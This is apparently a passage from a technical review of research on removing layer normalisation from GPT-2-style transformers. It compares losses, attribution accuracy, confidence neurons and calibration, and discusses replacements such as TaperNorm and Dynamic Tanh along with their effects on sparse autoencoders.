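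The next table gives the losses. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the data used for fine-tuning.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | Without layer normalisation | Filtered Pile: original | Control | Without layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
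| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Fine-tuning alone lowers the loss on OpenWebText and raises it on The Pile, so a comparison with only the original model would be misleading. Compared with the fine-tuned control, removing layer normalisation raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.07 on both datasets. Longer fine-tuning did not close this gap.

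### Attribution in the modified models

With constant scales, direct logit attribution should be exact. Baroni and colleagues used 1,000 texts to compare its estimates for every attention head in GPT-2 Small with the true effect of removing the head's output from the final stream vector. The average error, as a percentage of the average size of the true effect, was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without layer normalisation.

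The 49% is more informative than the zero, which follows from the algebra. It suggests that freezing the scale gives poor estimates for whole attention heads in an ordinary GPT-2, although Stolfo and colleagues found that freezing it made little difference for most single neurons. The 49% may not reflect the error in the model's probabilities, because it covers only the correct token's logit, and any error shared by all the logits cancels in softmax.

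Removing layer normalisation did not improve attribution patching, which is a fast approximation of activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one activation with the same activation from another prompt, and records how the output changes. Each replacement needs a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient, by multiplying the change in each activation by the output's derivative with respect to that activation. Neel Nanda had called layer normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity", and researchers suspected that it caused many of the errors, because the gradient does not reflect changes along the stream vector.

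Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out who receives something. For example, after "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the answer is "Anna". They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small. Averaged over the layers, the accuracy score was 0.026 lower without layer normalisation than in the control, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other non-linear parts.

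*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged but changes how the gradient is computed. It freezes the normalisation scale in the backward pass and applies special rules to other non-linear components, such as activation functions. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, on the same kind of prompt, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The method also did better than attribution patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, where Baroni and colleagues had seen no improvement. If layer normalisation is not the main source of error, most of these gains must come from the other rules, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of freezing the scale.

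### Shorter first tokens and idle confidence neurons

Removing layer normalisation also changed the models internally. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the version without layer normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. With a constant scale, a vector seven times as long as the others would give every sublayer inputs seven times as large, which is probably why training shortens it. The auxiliary loss also pushes the length down, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it.

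Attention sinks declined much less. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. Most sinks therefore don't need an unusually long vector at the first token, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks can form without massive activations.

The confidence neurons stopped working in the model without layer normalisation. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without layer normalisation. Fixing them at their average activations lowered the entropy (uncertainty) of the original model's predictions by more than 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. In the model without layer normalisation, it changed neither. The neurons still had large output weights, but lengthening the stream vector no longer affected the logits. The control's neurons had also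 become less effective, so fine-tuning caused part of the decline.

The medium-sized model without layer normalisation was overconfident: the average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034, up from about 0.019. In GPT-2 XL the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Losing the confidence neurons doesn't fully explain why models without layer normalisation do worse. When Baroni and colleagues disabled these neurons in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to that of the model without layer normalisation, but the losses of the two models still differed by about 0.06.

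### From "removable" to "unimportant"

Experiments that remove layer normalisation support the claim that a model can learn to do without it, with a small increase in average loss. It doesn't follow that the original model makes no use of it. Baroni and colleagues go further and conclude that layer normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. Heimersheim had drawn a similar conclusion from GPT-2 Small, and inferred that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour.

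The original model does depend on its varying scales, since it breaks when all of them become constant at once. Fine-tuning then gives the model hundreds of millions of tokens to learn to work without them. The auxiliary loss trains the model not to depend on the layer even before it is removed, because it pushes every token towards the same standard deviation, and dividing every token by the same number is a linear operation. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT likewise adapted through fine-tuning to the removal of its outlier dimensions.

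Evidence from inside the original models also counts against the broad conclusion. Their confidence neurons act through the final normalisation scale, and freezing the scale makes estimates of attention heads' direct effects wrong by about half on average. Attributions in a model without layer normalisation are exact for that model but may not hold for the original.

Average loss can also hide rare failures. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without layer normalisation had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although their median losses were nearly equal. Three texts caused almost all of the difference. In each, the failure began at a combination of characters missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab after a line break, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. A model with a final layer normalisation can't fail this badly, because the layer fixes the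 length of the standardised vector. The weights then set an upper limit on every logit, and therefore on the loss for any token, whereas a constant scale sets no such limit.

### What the final normalisation holds in place

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, explain why the final normalisation layer is a special case. While it is in place, the gradient has no component along the final stream vector, so training cannot lower the loss simply by making that vector longer, as it can once the layer is removed. For example, if the right token has a logit of 2 and its only rival a logit of 0, the model gives the right token a probability of 88%. Without the layer, doubling the vector doubles the logits and raises the probability to 98%. They prove that whenever the right token has the highest logit, the gradient of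 the usual loss pushes the vector to grow longer. In small models trained on simple children's stories, the logits did grow rapidly after the final normalisation was removed.

Their remedy is a penalty that holds the scale of the final vector at a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues use a similar auxiliary loss, but its target is the average of the current batch, so the vectors for all tokens can grow together without penalty. This may have contributed to their models' overconfidence.

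Kanavalau and colleagues also remove the layers differently. Their layer, TaperNorm, blends normalisation with a fixed rescaling. For RMSNorm it computes

$$g\,\frac{\gamma\odot h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot h$$

The gate $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training, at the same rate in every layer, so the method needs no schedule for removing layers one at a time. The constant $c$ makes the two parts match as closely as possible when the change begins. The layer is linear once $g=0$ and folds into the next one. The table shows how much worse each version of GPT-2 did on OpenWebText than the fine-tuned control.

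| Method | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baroni and colleagues, all layers | +0.067 | +0.025 | +0.014 | +0.025 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues, all but the final layer | +0.046 | +0.016 | +0.004 | +0.035 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues, all layers | +0.056 | +0.033 | −0.001 | +0.051 |

On the unfiltered Pile, their GPT-2 XL without any normalisation had a loss of 2.65, compared with 130 for the other method. Removing normalisation therefore does not always cause extreme failures, although the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the fixed target alone. Keeping the final normalisation gave a loss of 2.53 and made training more stable, but direct logit attribution is still an approximation in that model.

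Layer normalisation can also be removed during a model's original training, at least in small models. In story-writing models with 1 to 30 million parameters, removal raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5% when the final normalisation layer was kept and by 0.8% to 1.8% when it was removed too. In the largest of these models, removing the internal normalisation layers made text generation up to 1.18 times faster.

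*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gradually removed layer normalisation from another model of GPT-2's size, as part of an effort to let a solver, a program that tests logical and numerical statements, check explanations of a model's circuits. The model used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalisation layers with affine maps during fine-tuning on 1.3 billion tokens raised the loss by only 0.0087. A model trained from scratch with a bounded substitute for layer normalisation had a loss 0.11 higher than the fine-tuned model's.

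None of these experiments removes normalisation from a large recent model, and the largest model tested, GPT-2 XL, dates from 2019. Recent models often have massive activations, which a constant scale in place of normalisation would pass on at full size. Kanavalau and colleagues describe robustness to such outliers as an open question.

### Models trained without normalisation

A network can also do without normalisation from the start. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace each normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh, which applies the same S-shaped function to every coordinate:

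$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The single number $\alpha$ in Dynamic Tanh is learned. The function was chosen because layer normalisation in trained transformers often maps its inputs to its outputs along an S-shaped curve. Holding all but one coordinate fixed gives such a curve for RMSNorm. If $S$ is the sum of the squares of the fixed coordinates, RMSNorm maps the remaining coordinate $x$ to $\sqrt d\,x/\sqrt{x^2+S}$, which is nearly linear for small $x$ and levels off at $\pm\sqrt d$. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) proposes a function based on an inverse square root, and shows that it matches layer normalisation's treatment of outliers more closely than Dynamic Tanh does.

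Dynamic Tanh only partly solves the attribution problem, because components that write to the same coordinate still interact. It treats coordinates separately, so the component (2, −2, 0, 0) in the earlier example would not affect a readout of the third and fourth coordinates, and confidence neurons could not work by changing a shared divisor. But suppose two components each write 1 to the same coordinate, with $\alpha=1$. Dynamic Tanh turns their sum of 2 into 0.96, and removing either component lowers this to 0.76. Each then has an effect of only 0.20, although together they produce the whole 0.96. Baroni and colleagues therefore prefer a linear replacement for interpretability research.

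Zhu and colleagues report that transformers with Dynamic Tanh match or exceed normalised ones in image and language tasks, mostly without retuning. A later design, Derf, uses the error function, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)$, which is S-shaped like tanh. According to *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), Derf does better than layer normalisation, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh in vision, speech and DNA modelling, mainly because it generalises better rather than fitting the training data more closely.

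Whether replacing layer normalisation helps can depend on the amount of training data. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with layer normalisation and with Dynamic Tanh. At 64 million parameters, Dynamic Tanh gave a 27% lower validation loss than layer normalisation did when trained on 1 million tokens, but a 19% higher loss on 118 million. At 3.78 billion parameters and 118 million tokens, its loss was 28% higher. Verma attributes these results to the S-shaped function limiting what a model can memorise. With 1 million tokens, 49% of the function's inputs fell on its nearly flat ends, compared with 23% for 118 million. A piecewise linear function with the same limits had similar effects.

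In Llama-style models, two of six runs with Dynamic Tanh failed to learn at all. Verma traced this to the gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two activations together and can produce values large enough to reach the flat ends of the tanh curve. All of these models had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb is about 20. The results therefore don't contradict the successes at larger scale, but they show that Dynamic Tanh is not always a safe replacement for normalisation.

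### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Training the same probes and sparse autoencoders on a model before and after removing layer normalisation would test whether normalisation changes what interpretability methods can find. Heimersheim, Baroni and colleagues, and Kanavalau and colleagues report no such comparison. Baroni and colleagues have published their models without layer normalisation and the fine-tuned controls, which could be used for it. The comparison would need these controls because fine-tuning alone changed both the attribution errors and the confidence neurons.

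In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 216,000 parameters to use Dynamic Tanh instead of layer normalisation. They wanted to measure how the features of one autoencoder affect those of another in a later layer. One of their methods penalises the derivatives between the two sets of features, to keep the number of connections small. With layer normalisation, these derivatives take a lot of computation, because the divisor makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate. Dynamic Tanh made the calculation manageable. The study compares types of autoencoder with each other, not the model's features before and after the change.

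Another approach keeps the model unchanged and adapts the autoencoder to the normalisation. A standard autoencoder activates a feature in proportion to the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, so a long vector activates features more strongly than a short one with the same direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that the model's sublayers never receive this length. They replaced the inner product with a learned blend of cosine similarity and length. Training could have returned to the ordinary inner product, but every feature ended up with at most half the usual dependence on length. At equal reconstruction quality, the new features far more often matched concepts that people recognise, because fewer of them merely detected long vectors. The advantage did not hold for every task or every layer.

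Delisle and Tan, by contrast, found that normalising the vectors themselves made an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B worse. The two results are compatible, because Naihin and Stambler changed only how the autoencoder selects which features are active.
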